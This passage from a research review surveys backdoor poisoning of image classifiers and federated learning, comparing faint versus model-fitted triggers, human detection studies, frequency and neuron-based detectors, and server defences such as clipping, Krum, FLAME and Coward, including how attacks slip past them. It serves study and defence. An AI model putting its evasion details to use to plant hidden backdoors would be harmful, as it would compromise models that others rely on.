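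If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the looser of these two limits allows changes of about 18 steps out of 255 and the tighter one about a quarter of a step. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file would round away a quarter of a step. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, volunteers could hardly tell which images had changes of one to three steps, so the tight limit is much stricter than invisibility requires. Both FTA and IBA use a limit and report high success on colour photographs. *Venomancer*'s generator must also produce a different trigger for every possible target label, which makes its task harder. The result is therefore weak evidence that limiting the noise fails in general.

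### Faintness or fit

These triggers are both faint and fitted to the current model, while a white square is neither, so comparing them can't show which property helps.

In the toy example, the first trigger needed smaller changes because the model responded to it partly as it would to wheels. Its visibility to people made no difference. A large photograph of a wheel pasted over the cat might work just as well. Making the white square fainter could mean that the attacker needs larger changes. If the square had a tenth of its former strength and the new neuron's output fell from 1 to 0.1, the weight needed to beat the cat score would rise from just over 3 to just over 30. A real network has other ways to amplify a weak signal, but they also require changes to its weights.

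Qiao and colleagues come close to saying this. They warn that a generator designed for ordinary training can hide the trigger from people and still produce an unusual update. It keeps the triggered cat's features close to those of the original cat, when they need to resemble a truck's. Their plot of internal representations also suggests that matching the target class's features is what helps. The plot appears, from its caption and target label, to use Fashion-MNIST, one of the datasets where people can see the noise. The triggered images' features still overlapped with those of the target class.

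Other researchers have fitted triggers to the model without making them faint. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A3FL*, adapt a visible patch to the global model and to how it may change during training. Zhang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *Concealing Backdoor Model Updates in Federated Learning by Trigger-Optimized Data Poisoning*, aim to hide the malicious update rather than the trigger. They replace selected pixels outright and choose the replacements so that the update stays close to honest ones. If a visible trigger can do this, a trigger doesn't need to be faint to hide the update.

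There is less evidence on triggers that are faint but not fitted. Son Nguyen and colleagues tested faint digit shapes blended into CIFAR-10 pictures, with a different digit for each target label. The table compares their results with those of Dao and colleagues on the same dataset. In all of these tests, the server simply averages the updates.

| | Not fitted to the model | Fitted to the model |
|---|---|---|
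| Visible in the training images | Fixed patch: 58.2% | A3FL's patch: 96.9% |
| Faint in the training images | Blended digits: from below 10% to a peak of about 57% | IBA's noise: 100% |

Fitting made a large difference in both rows, and faintness without fitting did not help. But the blended digits come from a separate experiment in which the model had to learn ten triggers instead of one. The faintest triggers also changed pixels by only a fraction of a step, which left the model almost nothing to learn. A fair test would use a single target label and the same number of malicious clients throughout.

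The small advantage of IBA over A3FL's patch also doesn't show that faintness helps, because IBA's noise covers the whole picture and varies from one picture to the next, while the patch covers only a small area. The gap was much larger on FEMNIST, where IBA succeeded 97.6% of the time and A3FL only 60.1%, slightly less than the fixed patch's 65.2%. Dao and colleagues suggest that small grey pictures leave less room for tuning a trigger. A generator that can change every pixel has more room than a patch, whether or not the changes are visible.

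The cleanest test would vary only the limit on the generator's noise and measure how far each update lies from the honest ones. Qiao and colleagues varied the limit but measured attack success instead. Success was higher with larger noise, which suggests that fainter noise weakens the attack and that the fitting has to compensate.

Fitting may not hide the backdoor completely either. According to *Defending the Edge* (2025), images with A3FL's patch still stand out from real members of the target class in the model's internal representations. The paper's defence used this difference to cut the attack's success rate from 92.5% to 1.3%. A3FL uses a patch rather than FTA's noise, so this result doesn't refute the overlap that Qiao and colleagues found, but it shows that a fitted trigger doesn't guarantee an ordinary update.

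Researchers also disagree about whether fitting the trigger to the model makes a backdoor last. *SPA* recommends it because honest clients' training then has less to correct. *Coupled Trigger Optimization and Vulnerable Parameter Alignment for Persistent Backdoor Attacks*, a 2026 paper, likewise attributes its attack's persistence to matching the trigger with suitable directions in the model's weights. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue instead that honest updates can weaken a backdoor that relies on the same features as the ordinary task, so they try to keep the two tasks apart. They say fixed patterns also have this problem, whereas *SPA* describes such patterns as too separate from the ordinary task.

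Qiao and three of the same colleagues later used separate methods to hide the trigger and disguise the update. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Federated Learning through Frequency Domain* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), they hide the trigger in the picture's frequencies, again because a person may see it when the model is in use. They make the update look ordinary in a separate step, which limits the influence of the neurons most involved in the backdoor and pulls the malicious model towards an honestly trained one. An attacker worried only about detection by the server could use that step with a visible trigger.

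## Whether people and detection tools miss hidden triggers

Hiding a trigger is useful only if the trigger goes unnoticed. Most papers on hidden triggers support this claim of invisibility with similarity scores or a few example pictures, but some teams have asked people to inspect the images.

Nguyen and Tran tested WaNet, an attack that slightly warps images, on 40 people. They mixed images of 25 German traffic signs with a warped copy of each. Participants learned how the attack works and what its images tend to look like, then judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine. They accepted 38.6% of the warped signs as genuine, compared with 8.7% of signs with a visible patch.

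Participants could often tell warped signs from genuine ones. They rejected 61.4% of the warped signs and only 17.4% of the genuine ones, whereas people who were guessing would reject both equally often. Nguyen and Tran consider the 38.6% of warped signs that participants accepted "not far away" from the 50% that guessing would give, but this comparison leaves out the genuine signs. The warped signs that participants caught most often included a circle that wasn't quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge.

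Doan and colleagues tested LIRA, whose noise changes each pixel value by at most about one step out of 255, with the same study design. Their 40 participants rejected 39.2% of the triggered signs and 40.0% of the genuine ones, so they were guessing. The paper's figures for WaNet and the older attacks are identical to Nguyen and Tran's, which suggests that Doan and colleagues copied them and that no single group judged both WaNet and LIRA.

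Both teams tested their own attacks on a handful of pictures. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test of other people's attacks in *Hide and Seek*. They recreated ten backdoor attacks and ten kinds of adversarial example on six datasets, and collected 1,526 questionnaires from computer science students, each covering about 20 images or pairs of images. One group compared each picture with its original, another saw three clean pictures from the same dataset for reference, and a third had nothing to compare with.

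| Trigger and viewers | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Visible patch, viewers briefed (Nguyen and Tran) | 91.3% | 6.1% |
| WaNet, viewers briefed (Nguyen and Tran) | 61.4% | 17.4% |
| LIRA, viewers briefed (Doan and colleagues) | 39.2% | 40.0% |
| WaNet, original alongside (Liu and colleagues) | 28.5% | 5.2% |
| WaNet, three reference pictures (Liu and colleagues) | 17.8% | 12.5% |
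| WaNet, no reference (Liu and colleagues) | 32.6% | 23.7% |

WaNet was the hardest backdoor to notice in all three groups. Students who couldn't see the original images flagged WaNet images only five to nine percentage points more often than clean ones. Nguyen and Tran's participants did far better, probably because they knew to look for bent edges and because traffic signs have familiar shapes. The students saw a mixture of attacks and only had to say whether a picture looked suspicious. People who know the attack method may therefore notice triggers that casual viewers miss.

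Most of the other attacks were poorly hidden. The students flagged around 90% of the images with visible patches and 70% to 80% of those with noise triggers. Around half or more also noticed the noise in adversarial examples, which typically changed each pixel value by no more than 8 steps out of 255. That casts doubt on whether the sample-specific triggers of Yuezun Li's team are invisible, since their typical change is larger. But Liu and colleagues found noise harder to spot in large, detailed photographs, which Li's team used for its object task.

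One trigger in the study was an Instagram filter, which changes the colours of the whole picture. Students flagged it 98.6% of the time with the original beside it, but only 33% to 39% without it. So even a large change can go unnoticed if the result looks like an ordinary photograph.

This also makes similarity scores less useful, because they measure how much an image differs from the original. Of the 24 scores that Liu and colleagues computed, 11 correlated strongly with how often students noticed a change when they had both pictures, but none did when they had only one. LPIPS was among the best scores in the one-picture case, but its correlation was only moderate.

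Some recent triggers seem to go unnoticed even by people who expect them. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people learned what triggers usually look like and then tried to pick the one poisoned image out of five. With 200 such groups per dataset, they did no better than chance. *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger* (2023) used a similar task and also concluded that people could hardly detect its trigger, but its 20 participants judged only five groups each. Together with the LIRA test and the earlier one on the bit trigger, these results are strong evidence that a trigger can be invisible in practice, although many of the triggers that researchers have called invisible can be seen.

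### A clean picture with the wrong label

A person reviewing a training set sees the labels as well as the images, so they can notice the wrong labels in dirty-label poisoning even if the trigger is invisible.

A few wrong labels may not arouse suspicion, since ordinary datasets contain mistakes too. Liu and colleagues cite an estimated label error rate of 3.3% across ten datasets. Hidden triggers tend to need more poisoned images than visible ones, which makes it harder for an attacker to stay below that rate.

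*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen et al., 2026) compared ten backdoor attacks under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, a visible patch succeeded 100% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, or 150 images. If these all came from other classes, they would make up about 3% of the images with the target label. For WaNet and BppAttack, which hides its trigger by reducing the number of colour shades, the lowest rate tested on this dataset was 2%, or 1,000 images, because models have trouble learning such faint triggers from fewer examples. On the same assumption, those would make up about 17% of the images with the target label. Hiding the trigger can therefore make the labels more suspicious. WaNet and BppAttack avoid this problem only because their attacker controls the training, so nobody else has to see the data.

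An attacker who can't avoid a reviewer usually turns to clean-label poisoning, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. Stamping a white square on real sevens works poorly, because the model can recognise a seven by its shape without learning the square. Turner, Tsipras and Madry therefore alter the sevens first to make them harder to recognise, so that the square becomes the most useful clue. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash also keep the trigger out of the training set. They slightly change a picture of the target class so that a model's internal features for it resemble those of a picture from another class with the trigger on it. The reviewer sees a correct label and no trigger, and the attacker reveals the trigger only when using the backdoor.

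This limits the attacker to poisoning images that already belong to the target class, which make up 1% of the training set on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The attack also becomes less reliable. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Tajalli and colleagues found that the clean-label attack Narcissus succeeded about 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but only 33.1% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 13.6% on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. A visible patch with wrong labels succeeded 99.8% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 86.7% on Imagenette.

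The changes to the picture also tend to be larger, because the trigger has to compete with features that already explain the label. The students in *Hide and Seek* easily spotted clean-label images, with or without reference pictures. Saha and colleagues' method was among the noise triggers that they flagged 70% to 80% of the time. However, the 2026 test with groups of five images also used a clean-label attack, so the visibility may be a weakness of the older methods rather than of clean-label attacks in general.

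A malicious client in federated learning can avoid these costs by using wrong labels, which nobody else sees.

### Fine detail in the frequency spectrum

A detector can check for things that people overlook. Zeng and colleagues' frequency detector splits each picture into coarse and fine wave patterns, as JPEG compression does. Neighbouring pixels in an ordinary photograph usually have similar values, so the coarse waves are strong and the finest waves are very weak. The strength falls off roughly with the square of the frequency.

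Take four neighbouring pixels with values of 100, 100, 101 and 101. A simple measure of the finest detail is to add and subtract the values in turn and divide by four:

(100 − 100 + 101 − 101) / 4 = 0

Now suppose a trigger changes the pixels by +2, −2, +2 and −2, to 102, 98, 103 and 99. The average brightness is still 100.5, and a person would hardly see the difference. But the measure of fine detail is now

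(102 − 98 + 103 − 99) / 4 = 2

The change is small compared with the brightness of the picture and large compared with the amount of fine detail that was there before.

Zeng and colleagues found unusual amounts of fine detail in images carrying every existing trigger they examined, whether visible or hidden. A white square adds sharp edges. Blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels less alike. The faint L2 noise of Li and colleagues consists largely of fine detail.

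The detector caught 98.5% of triggered images on average. On CIFAR-10 it missed 9.5% of the white squares but almost none of the L2 noise, even though the noise was harder for people to see. A detector trained instead on ordinary pixel values caught 56.5% of the noise and 1.4% of the squares.

However, the frequency detector depends on being trained on clean images similar to those it will check. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and applied it to traffic signs, it still caught nearly all the triggers, but its accuracy was only 68%. Half the test set was clean, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 63% of the clean signs.

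Attackers can respond by avoiding fine detail. Zeng and colleagues found that an existing trigger worked too poorly once smoothed, but they could design smooth triggers that worked. A detector trained on strong smooth triggers also recognised weaker ones that were not in its training data. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) and *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) also choose a trigger's frequencies carefully, and the first proposes defences that alter the frequencies of incoming pictures. So a high detection rate against the triggers of 2021 doesn't guarantee one against later designs. All of these checks also require access to the pictures.

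### Prominent neurons in the weights

A defender who has only the model can look for neurons responsible for the backdoor. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) studied 12 attacks and 17 defences. Most of the attacks hide the trigger in the image or in the model's internal features. The main comparison tests all 12 attacks against nine of the defences, which try to remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Four prune suspicious neurons and five retrain the model.

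To see where a backdoor sits, Xu and colleagues measured how much each neuron reacts to the trigger:

trigger-activated change = average of ‖output with trigger − output without trigger‖₂

The average is over a set of clean images. In this work, a "neuron" is a channel, a group of weights that detects one feature across the whole image and outputs a map of where that feature appears. In the backdoored models, some of the 512 channels in the layer Xu and colleagues examined reacted much more strongly than any channel in a clean model. By switching off the strongest ones, they could remove the backdoor in all ten attacks they tested this way while keeping the model accurate on clean images.

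No real defender could take this measurement without the trigger. The nine defences look for indirect signs instead, such as unusually large weights, and most need a few clean images. The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10, averaged over each group of defences. Clean accuracy usually fell by one to five percentage points.

| Trigger | No defence | After pruning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
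| Visible patch | 100% | 33.9% | 29.8% |
| Blended cartoon | 100% | 39.7% | 62.0% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| BppAttack | 99.9% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 84.5% | 64.2% |

The two hidden triggers, WaNet and BppAttack, were much easier to remove than the visible patch. Xu and colleagues suspect that a small change to the picture needs a stronger reaction inside the model to alter its answer. The fainter white square in the earlier toy example needed a larger weight for the same reason.

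Narcissus survived best, although its changes to the image are among the largest. Its trigger imitates features of the target class, so the model can recognize it with neurons it already needs, and a defender can't remove those neurons without harming clean accuracy. This fits the argument that a trigger leaves fewer traces when it resembles features the model already uses, whether or not it is faint.

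The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with a different network, WaNet's success rate still averaged 49.2% after three of the defences, compared with 31.0% for the visible patch. AdvDoor, another faint trigger, averaged 86.7%, while BppAttack fell to 2.2%. Xu and colleagues also designed an attack that spreads the backdoor over many neurons. It withstood these defences better than the others, so backdoors commonly produce prominent neurons but don't have to.

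Removing a backdoor is also different from detecting one. A defender who prunes a model may remove a backdoor without learning that it was there, in which case the attacker isn't caught.

### Traces in images, features and weights compared

Tajalli and three colleagues measured all three kinds of trace for the same attacks. Two of the four also co-wrote the previous study. They used ten attacks, four datasets and three network architectures, and calculated 16 scores. Ten scores measure changes to the image, three measure how much the model's internal features differ between triggered and clean images, and three measure how concentrated the backdoor is in the weights.

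To combine scores with different units, they ranked the backdoored models on each dataset and averaged the ranks. On the resulting scale, 0 is the smallest trace and 1 the largest. These are the results for six of the attacks:

| Trigger | Image | Internal features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blended image | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
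| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

WaNet and BppAttack change the image little but leave about as large a trace in the weights as a visible patch does. Adap-Patch, designed to make triggered images resemble clean ones inside the model, is well hidden in the internal features but less so in the image and the weights. None of the ten attacks left the smallest trace in all three places.

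Making a trigger faint doesn't seem to reduce its trace in the weights. Across 76 backdoored models, the correlation between the image and weight scores was −0.24, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings and 0 no relationship. Fainter triggers may therefore leave larger traces, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.41 to 0.07, so there may be no relationship at all.

The image scores can also be misleading. On this scale the visible patch (0.37) looks almost as well hidden as WaNet (0.31), although people spotted the patch far more often. This happens because different scores rate small, bright triggers differently. On CIFAR-10, the patch has the smallest total change of all ten triggers because it changes very few pixels, but its largest change to a single value is about 40 times BppAttack's. A paper that reports only one of these scores can therefore make either the patch or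 BppAttack look fainter than the other.

A backdoor can also leave a small trace because the model never learned it. At the lower poisoning rate on Imagenette, neurons in the model attacked with BppAttack reacted less to the trigger than those under any other attack, but BppAttack succeeded only 1% of the time. At the higher rate, it succeeded 73.6% of the time, and the reaction was 150 times as strong. Tajalli and colleagues repeated their comparison without the attacks that succeeded less than 60% of the time, and the main results held.

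The results for the weights come almost entirely from one architecture, ResNet18. The scores don't apply to the study's transformer, and Tajalli and colleagues report them for only three attacks on its other network. Faint triggers can also be fragile. On the transformer, WaNet succeeded 22.1% of the time and BppAttack 3.5%, while the visible patch still reached 100%.

Some attackers use a fainter trigger in training than when the finished model is used, as Chen and colleagues did with their sunglasses. On CIFAR-10, Narcissus changes pixel values by at most 16 out of 255 in training images but by up to 48 in images shown to the finished model. The two attacks designed to blend in with clean internal features also strengthen their triggers when the model is used. Measuring only the training images would make these three attacks look better hidden than they are. A malicious client in federated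 learning would instead want the trigger to be stronger in training and fainter when the model is used.

### A server that has only the weights

Both studies trained their models in one place, on one dataset, so applying their results to federated learning is an inference. The server can inspect the weights of the global model, and in these studies WaNet and BppAttack were about as conspicuous in the weights as a visible patch. If the same is true in federated learning, a client that makes its trigger fainter gains no protection from a server that inspects the weights, and may make the backdoor easier to remove.

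How much the server could do with the weights depends on what else it has. Only one of the 16 scores that Tajalli and colleagues used can be calculated from the weights alone. Each channel has an upper limit on how strongly it can amplify a difference in its input, and the score is the highest of these limits in the model. On CIFAR-10, the score was 6.09 for a clean model. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it was 6.33 for a model with a WaNet backdoor and 6.59 for one with a visible patch. Retraining the same backdoored model with a different random seed typically changed the score by about 17%, so it couldn't reliably tell these three models apart.

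The server could still prune the model without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. One defence Xu and colleagues tested uses the same limit to find and remove suspicious channels, and it needs no images. It cut WaNet's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 2.1%, while clean accuracy fell by two points, but on the ImageNet subset it left the success rate at 99.8%. A server with some clean images of its own would have better options. One retraining method, using 1% of the training data, cut the success rates of both WaNet and BppAttack to about 1% or less on all three datasets.

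Federated training could make these traces weaker or harder to interpret. Averaging mixes the attacker's changes with everyone else's, and honest clients with unusual data may also produce unusual neurons. Neither study included FTA, IBA or *Venomancer*, whose generators fit the trigger to the current model. If the Narcissus results carry over, this could make their backdoors harder to prune than WaNet's.

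## What a server can learn from updates alone

A server that receives each client's update separately can examine it before averaging it with the others. An update is a list of numbers, one for each weight, so it has a size and a direction. Most defences compare clients' updates by size, direction or both. These measurements don't involve the images, so the trigger's appearance can matter only through its effect on the weights.

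### Limiting the size of each update

Model replacement relies on scaling, which makes the attacker's update unusually large. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) examines an obvious response, norm clipping, in which the server sets a limit M and shrinks any update whose L2 norm exceeds it:

clipped update = update / max(1, ‖update‖₂ / M)

Suppose the norm limit M is 1. An update that changes two weights by 3 and 4 has a norm of 5, so the server divides it by 5 and uses 0.6 and 0.8. An update that changes them by 0.3 and 0.4 has a norm of 0.5, so the server uses it unchanged.

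In the earlier example with ten clients, the attacker returned 4.50 for a weight of 0.50, a change of 4.00, which moved the average to the attacker's target of 0.90. If the server clips each change to at most 0.40, the new average is 0.54, the same as if the attacker had not scaled its update. Clipping therefore reduces the attacker's influence to that of an ordinary client. That much influence may still be enough for an attacker who controls several clients or takes part in many rounds.

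How well clipping works varies with the task. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping cut attack success on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26% without making the model less accurate. A tighter limit and a little random noise in the weights cut it to 16%. On a collection of Reddit comments, however, clipping alone left the success rate between 60% and 70% for three backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that their attack still worked under clipping and noise if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round. Limits and noise strong enough to stop it also made the model much worse at its ordinary task.

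### Averages that discard extreme values

The server can also replace the average with a statistic that is less sensitive to extreme values. Suppose five clients report changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 4.0 to one weight, and the 4.0 comes from the attacker. The ordinary average is 0.96. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other three, which gives 0.23. The median is 0.2. The server repeats the chosen calculation for every weight.

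Multi-Krum scores each update as a whole instead of comparing single weights. The score is the sum of the update's squared distances to its nearest neighbours, and the server averages only the updates with the lowest scores. With the same five numbers and two neighbours each, the attacker's score is 3.7² + 3.8² = 28.1 and no honest client scores above 0.02, so the server drops the attacker's update. Krum, the original version, keeps only the update with the lowest score.

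Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, tested such rules against visible patches. Four of the ten clients in each round were malicious. In one test, each attacker took part in a single round, and in another, attackers took part in every round. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Server's rule | Attack success, single round | Attack success, every round | Clean accuracy, every round |
|---|---|---|---|
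| Ordinary average | 80.5% | 84.7% | 77.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 5.8% | 91.8% | 75.2% |
| Median | 2.4% | 70.0% | 57.0% |
| Krum | 9.5% | 18.8% | 40.3% |

All three rules worked well against the single-round attack. Against the repeated attack, only Krum kept the success rate low, but it almost halved the model's clean accuracy. Attackers who take part in every round can plant a backdoor in small steps, and when four in ten clients push a weight in the same direction, their values are no longer outliers. But four in ten is far more than an attacker could realistically control in a large system of phones.

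### Comparing directions

An attacker who doesn't scale its update may still push the weights in an unusual direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The similarity between (1, 0) and (10, 0) is 1, because they point in the same direction despite their different sizes. The similarity is 0.8 between (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and 0 between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

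*FLAME* (2021) combines this measure with clipping and noise. The server compares every pair of clients' models by direction, groups similar ones together and leaves out the clients that don't fit. It then clips the remaining updates, using the median norm of all the clients' updates as the limit. If five updates have norms of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 10, the limit is 1.0, so if the largest came from an attacker who got past the grouping, it would be divided by ten. The server then averages the models and adds random noise in proportion to the limit, to weaken whatever remains of the backdoor. Because the limit is calculated from the updates, nobody has to guess M in advance.

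### Honest clients with unusual data

All these defences rely on honest updates resembling one another. But one phone may hold mostly pictures of cats and another mostly pictures of trucks, so honest training moves their weights in different directions. Suppose three honest clients report changes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, a fourth with unusual pictures reports 1.5, and the attacker reports 0.3. Multi-Krum gives the unusual client a score of 1.2² + 1.3² = 3.1, so it drops that client's update and keeps the attacker's. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a defence can't distinguish differences caused by a client's data from those caused by a backdoor.

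Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Coward*, measured how much this matters. They divided each dataset among 100 clients, either fairly evenly or very unevenly, and had one client plant a backdoor triggered by a visible spot. The table shows the share of malicious updates each defence caught and, in brackets, the share of honest updates it wrongly rejected. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters.

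| Dataset and division | Multi-Krum | FLAME |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fairly even | 93.5% (34.1%) | 99.0% (33.4%) |
| CIFAR-10, very uneven | 57.5% (38.1%) | 62.0% (37.5%) |
| CIFAR-100, fairly even | 98.0% (22.4%) | 97.0% (22.6%) |
| CIFAR-100, very uneven | 2.0% (33.1%) | 5.0% (32.8%) |
| EMNIST, fairly even | 100% (22.2%) | 100% (22.0%) |
| EMNIST, very uneven | 9.0% (32.3%) | 9.0% (32.1%) |

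The figures for CIFAR-100 and EMNIST imply that both defences rejected about three of the ten clients in each round. Rejecting three clients at random would have caught the attacker 30% of the time. With very uneven data, the defences caught it less than 10% of the time, so the attacker looked more normal than many honest clients. Li, Gu and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-10, the attacker's updates were slightly smaller than most honest ones and the defences tended to reject honest clients with large updates.

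A server that catches the attacker can still weaken the shared model by wrongly rejecting honest clients. The model most needs updates from hospitals with unusual patients, but these defences are especially likely to reject those updates. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) is designed to reduce this harm. It looks for anomalies layer by layer and replaces a rejected update with a scaled-down copy of one from a similar honest client. With uneven data, it wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of honest clients, compared with 31% to 32% for the nearest defence of similar strength, and kept attack success below 2.1%.

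Another response is to combine several kinds of evidence, including each client's past behaviour. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* takes this approach, arguing that an attacker who hides one kind of anomaly often creates another, for example in how its updates change over time.

### Planting a marker and checking whether it survives

Li, Gu and colleagues propose a defence, Coward, that uses a conflict between backdoors instead of comparing clients. When they planted one backdoor in a model and then a second with a different target label, the first faded much faster than under ordinary training. They suggest that a model treats all triggers as similarly strange features, so learning a new label for one disturbs the label it learned for another.

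The server uses this by planting a harmless backdoor of its own before it sends out the global model. The images it uses don't have to resemble the clients' images. If the clients are training on CIFAR-10, the server can use 1,000 handwritten characters. It teaches the model to give each kind of character a fixed label, such as "airplane" for a zero. It also warps 200 of the characters in a particular way and teaches the model to label them all "ship", and this second association serves as the marker.

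Clients then train as usual. An honest client's training weakens the marker somewhat, but a malicious client that trains the model to link a white square with "airplane" largely destroys it. The server tests every returned model on the 200 warped characters and leaves a model out of the average if it classifies fewer than 5% of them as ships. A model that still classifies 140 as ships has kept 70% of the marker, so the server accepts it. One that classifies only four as ships has kept 2%, so the server excludes it.

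In the tests with a visible spot, Coward caught at least 98% of malicious updates on all three datasets, however unevenly the data were divided. It wrongly rejected between 1.6% and 9.6% of honest ones. Even when attackers made up 70% of the clients and worked together, Coward caught all of them, whereas Multi-Krum caught about 30%. When the same share of attackers pursued separate goals, Coward caught 86.2%.

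Li, Gu and colleagues report that an attacker who tries to imitate the marker can lower the detection rate, but doing so weakens the attacker's own backdoor. A more basic limit is that the conflict arises between backdoors with different target labels, while those with the same label tend to support each other. The tests that varied the marker's label never set it to the attacker's label.

### Whether the trigger's appearance changes the update

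Making the trigger faint did not protect the attacker from Coward when Li, Gu and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10. With the warped marker, Coward caught 99.5% of malicious updates whether the trigger was a visible pixel pattern or a faint blended one, and 98.0% when it was a natural feature of the picture.

Another of their comparisons seems to favour faint triggers. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum caught 93.5% of malicious updates when the trigger was the visible spot but only 5.5% when it was faint blended noise, and FLAME's detection rate fell from 99.0% to 30.5%. However, the attacker with the faint trigger also halved its learning rate. Smaller training steps usually produce a smaller update, which could explain the drop whatever the trigger looked like.

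In *Color Matters*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) changed only the trigger's colour between attacks. They trained a model on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to classify hair as black, blond, brown or grey. Each of the ten clients had 1,000 pictures. The two malicious clients each used 300 pictures with a trigger, the 300 clean originals and 400 other clean pictures. The triggers were masks and sunglasses, in black or white, which an image-editing model added to the faces. The attackers wanted the model to mistake black hair for blond, or blond for black.

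The researchers ran the attack first without a defence and then against Multi-Krum. In the second case, the attackers also trained to keep their updates close to the global model. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Trigger and intended mistake | No defence: black | No defence: white | Multi-Krum: black | Multi-Krum: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, black hair → blond | 84.7% | 91.7% | 71.8% | 86.1% |
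| Mask, blond hair → black | 99.9% | 91.3% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Sunglasses, black hair → blond | 87.9% | 94.1% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| Sunglasses, blond hair → black | 96.6% | 93.0% | 97.7% | 94.9% |

The colour closer to the target hair colour did better in all eight comparisons, by 2.8 to 14.3 percentage points. The largest gap is unreliable because the results for the black mask against Multi-Krum had a standard deviation of 35.5 points. But the consistent pattern shows that a trigger's appearance can affect how well a federated backdoor works.

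Neither mask colour was better in general. The advantage came from resembling the target class, which supports the earlier argument that a trigger's fit to the model matters more than its faintness. The result doesn't show that hiding the trigger helps, because a white mask is as easy to see as a black one. Colour may matter more here than usual, because the model's whole task is to tell colours apart.

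Herath and colleagues measured attack success but did not report how unusual the updates looked or how often Multi-Krum rejected them. FTA's updates resembled honest ones more than a white-square attacker's did, but its noise was both faint and fitted to the model, so either property could explain the resemblance. Zhang, Gong and Reiter kept updates looking ordinary with carefully chosen visible triggers. The best available evidence therefore suggests that a trigger's appearance can affect the update a server receives, but that a trigger doesn't have to be invisible for the update to look ordinary.

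### Defences that need help from clients

Some defences require clients to send more than an update. *SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) studies federated prompt learning with CLIP, a large model that matches pictures to text. CLIP turns both into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and chooses the class whose description has the closest embedding to the picture's. Clients train only the prompt, a short list of numbers that goes in front of each class name, and send it to the server instead of millions of weights.

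A quarter of the clients were malicious and added faint noise to some of their pictures. To find them, the server trained a detector in advance on a separate set of pictures, some clean and some with the same kind of noise. The noise is hard to see, but it has to shift a picture's embedding to change the model's answer. During training, clients sent embeddings of their pictures along with the prompt, and the server left out the clients whose embeddings were most suspicious.

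| Server's rule | Flowers: attack success | Textures: attack success | Aircraft: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 41.7% | 34.8% | 93.9% |
| Norm clipping | 22.0% | 37.5% | 86.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 12.3% | 31.0% | 83.1% |
| Median | 10.4% | 28.1% | 79.4% |
| FLAME | 3.8% | 8.7% | 16.4% |
| SABRE-FL | 1.1% | 6.8% | 7.6% |

SABRE-FL did best on all three of these datasets and hardly changed clean accuracy. But it relies on embeddings of clients' pictures, which may reveal something about those pictures, so it isn't detection from updates alone. The server also has to assume a maximum number of malicious clients and rely on them to send truthful embeddings of their poisoned pictures, which clients already willing to falsify their training may not do.

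FLIP relies on honest clients to weaken the backdoor, so the server doesn't need to identify attackers. Each honest client searches the global model for patterns that push its own pictures into another class, much as Neural Cleanse does. It then trains on pictures stamped with these patterns but still correctly labeled. If the search has found something close to the real trigger, this training counteracts the attackers' by teaching the model to ignore the trigger. FLIP also rejects the finished model's low-confidence predictions, for example those below 40% on CIFAR-10, because the training tends to lower the model's confidence on triggered pictures.

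FLIP cut the success rate of the attack repeated in every round from 100% to 1.9% on handwritten digits, from almost 100% to 17.7% on Fashion-MNIST and from 84.7% to 22.9% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by 2.1, 7.4 and 6.6 percentage points, respectively. Zhang, Tao and colleagues also prove that the method raises the model's error on triggered pictures if the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one. The proof covers a model with one layer of weights, trained by one honest client and one malicious one.

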